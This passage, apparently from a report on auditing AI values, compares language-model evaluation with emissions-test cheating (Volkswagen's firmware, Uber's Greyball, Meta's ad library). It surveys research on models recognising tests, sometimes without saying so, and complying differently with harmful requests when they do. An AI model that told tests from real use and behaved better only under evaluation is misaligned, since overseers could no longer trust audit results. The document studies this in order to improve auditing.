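They then restored the pressure and reworded the question slightly, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5's positions under two of the ten wordings were further apart on the political map than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's were in 2020. Across all ten wordings, the model contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions.

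Finally, the researchers asked two models to write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the questionnaire but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did the same with 23. No proposition went from disagreement in the questionnaire to agreement in writing, so the questionnaire may partly have measured a readiness to agree.

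The writing task was still artificial, because few people order a chatbot to take a side on a one-sentence proposition. Answers in this task also changed with the wording, on 10 propositions for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Surveys of moral and cultural values

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys that people in 15 countries had answered, and varied the format by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but both often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A report that a model "thinks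 like" one country rather than another could therefore result from the format of the questions.

The researchers also ran a less direct test, in which GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models chose between the versions. The prompt gave the model the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. The role significantly changed the models' choices on three of the six cultural dimensions, although the researchers had picked roles in which people should agree on what makes a good letter.

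Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim, by Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The earlier study had made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option.

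Khan and colleagues conclude from this that the test produced the ranking. That is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias, but the neutral answer isn't necessarily the true one either. An aid agency using the model to decide which of two projects to fund could not accept "no preference", so the forced choice would be the more realistic test. The neutral scale is more realistic for someone who only asks whether all lives matter equally.

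### An instrument with a known margin of error

Models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some of the change in a score is noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure how much. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or declining unneeded power. Kaplan calibrated an instrument made up of a set of questions and a second model that scores the answers.

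To measure how much scores vary by chance, the first test had each of 40 model configurations answer every question in two separate rounds. On questions about self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Kaplan next needed to test the instrument on models with known differences. Kaplan retrained each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice from zero to 100% across the models. The instrument's scores should have changed as that share rose.

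The smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that was about 3 points in the best case and 11 in the worst. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. A better scoring model would have helped little, because most of the noise came from the models being tested.

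The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers, and operators can switch this off to save time and money. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
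| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Even when three-quarters of its training answers were harmful, the model was indistinguishable from a well-trained one as long as it reasoned before answering. An audit with reasoning on would certify the model only for that setting, much as the old European driving cycle certified cars with the air conditioning off.

Kaplan tested only two small open models and caused the damage deliberately. The questions also look like test questions, and Kaplan concedes that a model able to recognise a test could defeat any measurement of this kind. Calibration shows how precise an instrument is, but even a precise instrument can measure behaviour under conditions that rarely occur in use.

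### Whether a model has values to measure

Given this instability, one objection is that value audits have nothing to measure. A car's emissions don't depend on what the inspector asks, but a language model's opinions seem to change with every questionnaire. Some researchers describe chatbots as role-players that can take on many characters, and if so, there is no single set of values to find. Khan and colleagues come close to this view when they call the models' outputs largely constructed responses to how researchers ask.

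Röttger and colleagues take a middle position. The models they tested gave the same answer to some propositions however they put the question, and developers do train models to have default positions, so it makes sense to ask what those defaults are. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, citing a 2024 finding by David Rozado that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. But the same models could still lean differently in use. When Röttger and colleagues asked for written pieces instead of questionnaire answers, about two-thirds of the changed answers on economic propositions shifted from left to right.

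A regulator can audit a model without settling this dispute. The objection applies to general traits, such as "this model is left-wing" or "this model is fair", that are supposed to hold wherever people use the model. An auditor can instead measure behaviour in a specific use, such as how often a particular model, with a particular employer's instructions and settings, interviews a White candidate and rejects an otherwise identical Black one. Anyone can calculate that rate from the model's decisions, whether or not those decisions reflect a real value. Gao and colleagues put the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 2.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43.

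The objection overstates how much cars differ in this respect. A car's emissions per kilometre also depend on how it is driven, so no car has a single figure. In km77.com's road tests, the figures were much lower once the drivers slowed down.

Unlike AI auditors, car engineers know which conditions matter. They can predict that hard acceleration and air conditioning will burn more fuel. Nobody had a theory that predicted Karvonen and Marks's finding that written reasoning removed a racial gap and a demand for selectivity restored it. AI auditors therefore can't safely pick a few conditions by judgement and need to sample them from actual use.

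Measuring rates instead of traits requires more testing. If a model had a general trait of fairness, one test would cover every use. Without such a trait, each use needs its own test, and the disagreement between results for bedtime stories and language exercises suggests that results don't carry over even between similar uses. Rates also go out of date, as the reversal of the racial gap between 2023 and later models shows.

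A narrow confidence interval can also mislead. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo accounts for chance in the choice of postings and candidates, but not for variation in the prompts an employer might have written. To estimate the rate in real use, an auditor needs the prompts that employers send. Researchers have begun to study values in real conversations, but the experiments described here used prompts that researchers wrote. Lum and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own writing tasks and say that a better test would need more public data on how people use these models.

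## Software built to recognise an inspector

Volkswagen built cars to behave differently in a test than in use, whereas nobody built the language models in those experiments to do so. From the 2009 model year, its American diesels carried software that kept the exhaust clean while the driving fitted a test cycle and weakened the emissions controls once it didn't. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of NOx in normal driving.

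### How the cars recognised a test

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the software. They collected firmware, the program stored in a car's engine computer, from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify cars. The enthusiasts also trade design documents from Bosch, which made the computer and wrote its code. Those documents describe the test-recognising switch in detail, under the name "acoustic condition".

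When the engine starts, the software checks that the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140°C and that the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level. Almost any start meets these conditions, so nearly every drive begins in the clean mode.

The computer then compares the time since the car set off with the distance it has covered. A test cycle fixes both. The urban part of the NEDC takes 780 seconds and covers about 4 kilometres, so a car that has gone 8 kilometres by then can't be on that test. For each known cycle, the firmware stores a band of distances that a car on the test could have covered at each moment. Once a drive has left every stored band at least once, the car switches to its road mode. The design documents show no bands in 2006, five in 2007 and seven in 2009, and some later firmware had ten.

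The EPA also listed steering wheel position among the signals, and this became the best-known detail of the scandal. A driver has no reason to steer a car that is being tested on rollers. But Contag and colleagues found a steering check in only four versions of the firmware, all for the Passat and all apparently released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating. The check applied to three of the ten bands. At least two of those were loose, and one fitted ten different test cycles. A loose band also fits much ordinary driving, and the steering check helped to distinguish that driving from a test.

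The only mistake the software had to avoid was entering road mode during a test, because the car would then fail. Staying in clean mode on the way to the shops did Volkswagen almost no harm, so the software kept the car in clean mode until the evidence ruled out a test. An inspector who varied the official test a little, without leaving the band, would still have measured clean exhaust.

### What the switch changed

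Keeping a diesel engine's emissions low all the time is expensive. One way to cut NOx is to feed some of the exhaust back into the engine, but this produces more soot, which clogs the filter meant to catch it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filters would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the company had to make them last 120,000. Other methods burn extra fuel or use up a fluid that needs refilling.

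In test mode, the software changed how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust it recirculated. The switch is connected to at most two engine subsystems in the documents from 2005 and to as many as ten in those from 2009. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to look for the switch in other firmware and found it in 406 of the 924 versions the program could analyse. At least one band was active in 333 of these. The versions aren't a random sample, and a version may run in many cars or few, so the 44% of versions with the switch is a poor guide to the share of cars on the road that have it.

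The laboratory could not detect any of this because its instruments measured only the exhaust, which really was clean during the test. Repeating the test would have given the same result, so, as in Kovařík and colleagues' example, a thousand passes would have provided no more evidence than one.

A simpler design doesn't need to recognise the test. Contag and colleagues also examined the diesel Fiat 500X, which traps NOx and has to purge the trap regularly, using extra fuel. The Bosch documents give one set of purging rules for the approval test and another for "real driving". The test rules stop applying 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, and the car then purges less often. The NEDC lasts 1,180 seconds, so a timer was enough to keep the test rules in force throughout it. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and the researchers indeed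 found no sign that the Fiat compared its speed or distance with a test cycle.

### Three diesels on Californian roads

A team at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions in 2013 by testing cars on the road, without looking at any software. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests, which covered three diesel cars. The ICCT commissioned the work after European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the NOx limit on average. The award was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), a small sum by the industry's standards.

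The report called the cars A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens, and the third was a BMW. Cars A and B had the same 2-litre engine but different equipment for removing NOx. The team rented two cars and got the third from a private owner. It checked all three for fault codes and found none, so a broken part was unlikely to explain high readings.

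A portable Horiba analyser sampled the exhaust continuously while the cars drove five routes: a motorway run into Los Angeles, city driving in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. The team also drove Car B nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, tested Cars A and B on rollers in its laboratory, which also let the team check the portable analyser against laboratory instruments.

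| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx on the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen, NOx trap) | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen, urea injection) | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under 40% of the limit |
| C (BMW, urea injection) | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

Per kilometre, Car A therefore emitted something like 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as on the rollers.

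Extra weight and road conditions can't account for a gap of this size. The people and equipment made Car A about 150 kilograms heavier than the weight used in its official test, and real roads have hills and traffic jams, which would be expected to raise emissions somewhat. But Car A was also far over the limit on the Los Angeles city route, which was, with small changes, the drive that regulators had used as the model for the American test cycle. The engines were already warm, which should have lowered their emissions. Car C mostly met the limit on the same five routes, although it drove the Los Angeles city route on a public holiday, when traffic was light.

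The trip to Seattle also showed that Car B's equipment could work outside a laboratory. Its emissions averaged six times the limit over the whole trip, but they fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars could not support general claims about diesel technology, and they did not accuse anyone of cheating. A road test can show that a car emits more in use than in the laboratory, but the cause could be a defeat device, poor design or equipment that works badly at low exhaust temperatures.

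### From an odd result to an admission

Finding the cause took more than another year. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unexpected driving conditions had caused the readings, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board then tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the update made only a limited difference.

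Its engineers next wrote their own laboratory test, in which the car repeatedly drove one part of the official American cycle. NOx emissions rose as the test went on. The car was still on rollers in a warm room, and each stretch of driving came from the official schedule, but the test as a whole no longer matched a known one. The firmware analysis suggests this worked because a car repeating one part of a cycle will eventually have travelled the wrong distance for the time elapsed.

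Volkswagen's explanations did not fit the new results, and the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without one that did. Volkswagen then admitted that its cars contained the software. On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation, a formal allegation of lawbreaking. It covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*), about 482,000 cars in all (Automotive Fleet, *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs*, 2015). A second notice followed on 2 November for cars with 3-litre engines, including Porsches (EPA, *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected*, 2015).

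Volkswagen soon said the problem affected about 11 million cars worldwide. By early 2020 it had spent more than €31 billion on fines, settlements, repairs and legal costs. The road tests that led to this had cost about as much as two or three of the cars.

### Older cases, and a gearbox

Volkswagen had settled a similar case in 1974, paying $120,000 after the EPA accused it of failing to disclose temperature-sensing switches that could turn off pollution controls on some 1973 models. A cold morning might trigger such a switch, but a laboratory kept at a steady, mild temperature would not.

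Contag and colleagues recount that Cadillacs made by General Motors from 1991 to 1995 burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This cured a stalling problem but put carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. The official test was run with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

The largest American case before Volkswagen's involved lorries. In October 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled a case covering about 1.3 million engines. The government valued the settlements at about $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties. It alleged that the engines' software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady motorway driving, which saved fuel but raised NOx emissions. The official test was mostly stop-and-go, so it included little of the steady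 driving in which lorries burn most of their fuel.

Carmakers have often defended such devices as legitimate solutions to engineering problems, and many have settled without admitting guilt, according to *Volkswagen's emissions cheating scandal has a long, complicated history* (2017). The defence can have some merit, since stalling is a real fault and an engineer who fixes it may never think about the test. The line between tuning and detection is therefore less clear than Volkswagen's case suggests. A switch tied to the air conditioning responds to something the test leaves out, so it has much the same effect as a switch that identifies the test.

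Volkswagen faced a further allegation in November 2016, when the German newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that California's regulator had found software in some automatic cars from its Audi brand that chose gears for low CO2 emissions until the driver turned the steering wheel by more than 15 degrees. The gearbox then changed gear normally, and the car used more fuel. Volkswagen acknowledged that gearboxes that adapt to the driving situation could distort test results, but did not accept that this one existed to cheat. If the report was right, the group had also used test recognition in gearboxes, in petrol cars as well as diesels, to lower CO2 rather than NOx.

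### Uber's inspectors

Unlike a car, an online service can recognise the individual inspector. Uber began offering rides in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit, and city officials tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides through the app. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify likely officials from signs such as requests made near enforcement agencies and credit cards that appeared to belong to government workers (Fortune, 2017). Officials then saw no cars available or had their rides cancelled.

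The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to officials, and refused them 29 rides between 5 and 19 December. According to the Portland Mercury, one account made 26 of the 29 requests, so the city's testing relied largely on one person.

One official booked four rides within half an hour outside a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled. Willamette Week's *Portland Launches Investigation of Uber for Evading Regulators* (2017) notes that the evasion was obvious to inspectors at the time. They didn't learn how it worked until March 2017, when The New York Times exposed Greyball. Greyball was part of a wider programme Uber had set up to exclude people it thought were misusing or targeting its service, and Uber's top lawyer had approved it.

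The city then had to find out whether Uber had kept using Greyball after it got a permit in April 2015. A company might send its best drivers to known inspectors instead of refusing them, and the inspectors would not notice. Portland could compare two sets of inspections. In the city, officers hailed cars through the app, but at the airport they walked up to drivers waiting in a car park, where Uber could not have picked the driver for them. If Uber had been favouring inspectors, drivers should have done markedly better in the app inspections. Drivers failed both kinds of inspection at similar rates and for similar reasons.

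This is good evidence against a large effect, from a programme of more than 3,500 inspections of taxis and ride-hailing cars. It isn't conclusive, because drivers who wait at airports may differ from those in the city for other reasons, and the bureau warned that it could not prove a negative. The comparison is still a useful design because it requires no access to the company's software, only some inspections that the company can't predict.

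### Meta's advertisement library

Predicting what an inspector will look at can be enough to influence the result, even without knowing who the inspector is. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), first published at the end of December 2025, describes internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the public library of advertisements on its platforms to judge how well the company dealt with scams.

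According to the documents, Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for to find fraudulent advertisements. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted any advertisements that looked fraudulent. In one week they found fewer than 100, with none on the last four days. One stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries and used the method there.

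Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it disingenuous to suggest that removing scam advertisements was misleading. He said that the company had removed them from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. A spokeswoman told The Blaze that Reuters had not shared the documents with Meta (*Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation*, 2026).

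Stone's reply is partly persuasive. Volkswagen's cars were clean only during the test, whereas the scams Meta deleted were gone for everyone, and by Reuters' account all users of the library saw the same results. Meta's method is closer to tuning a product for a test than to recognising an inspector. But it can still ruin the measurement. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and a regulator's usual searches would find 300 of them. Deleting those 300 would cut the regulator's count to zero but reduce the real total by only 3%.

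Nobody outside Meta has published a count based on other searches, so it is unknown whether the difference in Japan was anything like that large. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the European Commission, which said it had found millions of scam advertisements, has since made a preliminary finding that Meta broke EU law in its handling of them. Meta firmly rejected the finding, which concerns scams in general and not the library searches.

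### What made these tests easy to beat

In all these cases, the company could predict the test. Regulators had mostly made it predictable for good reasons, since a fixed driving schedule keeps results comparable and a carmaker that fails can't blame bad luck. A secret or random test gives up some of that fairness, so regulators can't simply make all testing unpredictable.

The signals that marked a test were as varied as distance covered, air conditioning, a credit card and a search for a celebrity's name. A regulator who removes one signal leaves the others, and Volkswagen added new ones over time. Listing possible signals and disguising them one by one is therefore a weak defence. The California engineers and the Portland inspectors did better by changing the test and comparing the results with those of the usual procedure.

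In each case, someone could also have estimated in advance what the company would lose by complying fully. Volkswagen would have worn out its filters, and Uber would have had to stay out of Portland until it got a permit. Meta's staff estimated that the rule they hoped to avoid, verifying every advertiser, would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue. A regulator with limited money for extra checks could start where the supplier would lose most by complying.

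Measurements outside the official procedure showed that Volkswagen's cars emitted more on the road than in the test, but didn't explain why. Regulators got Volkswagen to admit the reason by threatening to withhold approval. Journalists with inside information explained the Uber and Meta cases. Without such leaks, Portland would have known only that its inspectors had trouble getting a ride, and Japanese regulators only that they were finding fewer scams.

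## AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's cars could recognise an emissions test because engineers wrote code for it, but a language model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone writing such code. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term does not imply consciousness. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) say they use "aware" loosely, to describe what a model's responses suggest, and do not mean to compare it with human awareness.

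A model that recognises tests may behave the same way in them as it does elsewhere. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 95% of the time when it classifies a prompt as a test and 85% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 80% of an auditor's prompts as tests, it will score 93% in the audit. If it also misclassifies 20% of ordinary requests as tests, 87% of its answers in ordinary use will be acceptable. The gap of 6 points is the difference between the two classification rates (80% minus 20%) multiplied by the difference between the two rates of acceptable answers (10 points), so it disappears if either difference is zero. The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that recognising them changes how models behave.

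### How recognition can arise from training

A language model first learns to predict text. Ferrara points out that this text includes a lot about evaluation, monitoring and AI safety, so the model also learns what tests look like. Developers then train the model to give responses that human raters prefer, which rewards any habit that does well in situations resembling a rating. Finally, developers compete on published benchmarks and adjust each new model to score higher on them.

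Researchers can check part of this account with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at successive stages of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined these copies with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score. Even in copies trained only to predict text, the probe could separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. The separation became clearer after training on example answers and then changed little. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 open models and found that training to follow instructions improved recognition more than increasing model size did.

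Training unrelated to safety can have a similar effect. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran a joint study (Schoen and colleagues), introduced in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* reports that the team compared early and late copies of a model from an experimental training run devoted purely to capabilities. The share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This measure counts only explicit reasoning, so the model may have become better at spotting tests or just more inclined to mention them.

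### Ferrara's definition of an AI defeat device

Ferrara defines a defeat device for AI by its inputs and outputs, so the definition applies whether a company installed the mechanism or training produced it. Let M be the model and φ the test's stated criterion for passing, such as the share of harmful requests refused. The model has a defeat device if some property of the input, π, which is either present (1) or absent (0), meets three conditions:

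- *Discriminator.* The property is more common in tests than in use, or less common: P_test(π) ≠ P_use(π).
- *Concealed swap.* The model's outputs depend on the property, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operators disclose this.
- *Favourable gap.* The average score in tests exceeds the average score in use by at least some positive margin Δ: E_test[φ(M)] − E_use[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0.

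A chatbot that refuses a request and openly says that it looks like a tester's trick doesn't have a defeat device, because it discloses its change in behaviour. Of the 30 published cases that Ferrara classifies, 19 arose through training and 11 were engineered, although the collection isn't a representative sample.

Ferrara excludes mere mismatches between test and use, arguing that no property of the input triggers the change, but the formulas don't quite rule them out. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, the property could be a description of the employer's culture. A bare test omits it, a real employer might well include it, it changes the model's decisions, and nobody declared it as a trigger. The model also looks less biased without it. Ordinary sensitivity to context can therefore meet all three conditions. A stricter definition would require the property to change the model's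 behaviour because it indicates a test, but that is much harder to establish from inputs and outputs alone.

To find defeat devices, Ferrara proposes a procedure called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing. The auditor keeps the task the same and varies one kind of cue at a time:

- the format of the prompt
- technical information that accompanies it
- who seems to be asking
- how closely the inputs resemble known test material
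- signs of oversight

If one kind of cue changes the model's behaviour a lot and the others hardly change it, the model is probably responding to that kind. The procedure can be used on commercial models without access to their internals, but it would miss any cue outside the five kinds. Ferrara proposes the procedure but reports no experiment showing that it works.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was an AUROC of 0.83.

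The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.0. A model with an AUROC of 0.83 ranks 83 of every 100 such pairs correctly, but it would not necessarily spot 83% of tests, because that share also depends on how high a rating must be before the model calls a transcript a test.

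EvalDetectBench uses a newer collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary chats and coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions, such as whether someone will use the output or grade it. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Some questions work well on one model and poorly on another, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination for each model from a pool of 20 questions.

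The twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For each of the three companies with several entries, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose the most, but its oldest entry was a small model, Haiku, and its newest a large one, Opus, so size may explain part of the rise. Scores from different collections can't be compared directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 here but had scored 0.83 in the earlier study.

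The choice of model that writes a transcript can distort measurements of test recognition, because the style of the model's answers affects how test-like the transcript seems. Li and colleagues had six models each write answers in coding conversations from ordinary use and judge one another's transcripts. None of these transcripts came from a test, so it shouldn't have mattered who wrote them, but the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. A researcher who took the examples of ordinary use mostly from that model would make recognition look better than it is. The effect can also change which model ranks highest. Having the judge rewrite the end of each conversation didn't remove the effect, so Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts written by models from the judge's own family.

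Models may also recognise only the format of a test. In the study by Nayan and colleagues, 24 of the 37 open models recognised tests better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers used prompts in which some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. Those models had mostly learned to spot the layout of a benchmark. Even this limited awareness may be enough to spoil an audit made up of multiple-choice questions, because people rarely write to a chatbot that way.

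Another objection is that asking a model about tests may itself prompt it to identify transcripts as tests (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*). AUROC partly deals with this because it depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, and the ranking stays the same if the question raises every rating equally. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

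Nguyen and colleagues applied a linear probe to Llama 3.3 70B instead of asking the model whether it was being tested. The probe classified most of the prompts in three collections designed to test deception as test-like, including every prompt in one of them. In a fourth collection, whose short entries described fairly realistic situations, it classified only 37% of the prompts as test-like.

### Recognition that a model does not mention

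Companies usually measure recognition by having a second model search the first model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This is cheap and doesn't alter the prompt, but it misses recognition that the first model doesn't put into words.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two Claude models. When asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who looked only at unprompted mentions would conclude that recognition had become rarer.

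In principle, researchers could look for unspoken recognition in a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues tried this with a probe on six open models, using 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of recognising a test. The probe's scores barely correlated with the remarks about being tested that did appear, and for four of the six models a random direction in the internal activity did about as well. The models may have recognised tests without saying so, or the probe may have measured something else. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knew which prompts a model had taken for tests.

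In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues reported training a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without discussing in its reasoning whether it was being tested. The sign appeared in nearly every answer to two exam-style benchmarks, but in only 5% of answers to harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, compared with 15% of replies to real users' messages. Telling the model in its instructions that the conversation was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every set of prompts.

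The researchers then tested whether any of three families of methods for reading internal activity could predict the sign before it appeared. The best versions from each family had median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts. On one set, none of the three did reliably better than chance.

This was supposed to be an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues and announced recognition by writing the section sign. But the sign mostly followed exam-like questions rather than suspicion about a user's motives, so a method built to detect that kind of suspicion could fail here and still work elsewhere. The study also used a single, specially trained model. Even so, the result means that an auditor can't yet rely on these methods to certify that a model mistook a test for ordinary use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams also found, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized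 Evaluation Awareness*, that behaviour can still differ between test and use after remarks about tests disappear.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Abdelnabi and Salem tested this by changing the models' internal recognition of tests. They gave three open reasoning models 150 harmful tasks, each in one version with a real name and another with an obviously made-up one. For example, one task was to forge an academic record from Stanford University or from "Test University". A model counted as complying if it used the document-writing tool it was given. All three complied much more often when the name was made up. QwQ-32B complied 70% of the time with made-up names and 36% with real ones.

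The researchers then edited the models to strengthen or weaken the internal pattern that accompanied remarks about being tested. The table gives the compliance rate for the tasks with real names.

| Model | Unedited | Recognition weakened | Recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

Weakening Qwen3's recognition that it was being tested made it comply with harmful prompts twice as often, so an ordinary safety test may make that model look safer than it is. The same edit made QwQ somewhat safer, so a test may make QwQ look less safe than it is. But the edits made no significant difference to compliance on two other sets of harmful prompts, where the models wrote free text and another model judged the result. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that such answers are harder to judge. They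 also acknowledge that the models' remarks about being tested are mixed with other ideas, such as whether a scenario is fictional, so an edit may change those too.

The effects may differ because models recognise different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from its remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. A single measure of "awareness" would combine the two. Qwen3-32B complied with 24 to 46 percentage points more of the requests when its remarks were about following instructions than when they were about boundaries.

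Two experiments on commercial models found that recognising a test made the models behave better. The joint study by OpenAI and Apollo found that reasoning about being evaluated made OpenAI's o3 take fewer covert actions. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

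The study closest to a value audit is *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. The researchers repeated their main experiment with a sentence at the start of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. This greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. Without the sentence, most models showed little or no sign of recognising the test, but companies often publish only summaries of a model's reasoning, which may omit any mention of a test. The added sentence may also work simply as a warning to be careful, in which case it would reduce bias in ordinary use too.

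Other researchers have found little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and removed such remarks where they already appeared. Donnelly and colleagues report that this had at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study in which only five of 25 models complied at noticeably different rates depending on the apparent context. It also notes that the existing behavioural studies used only English.

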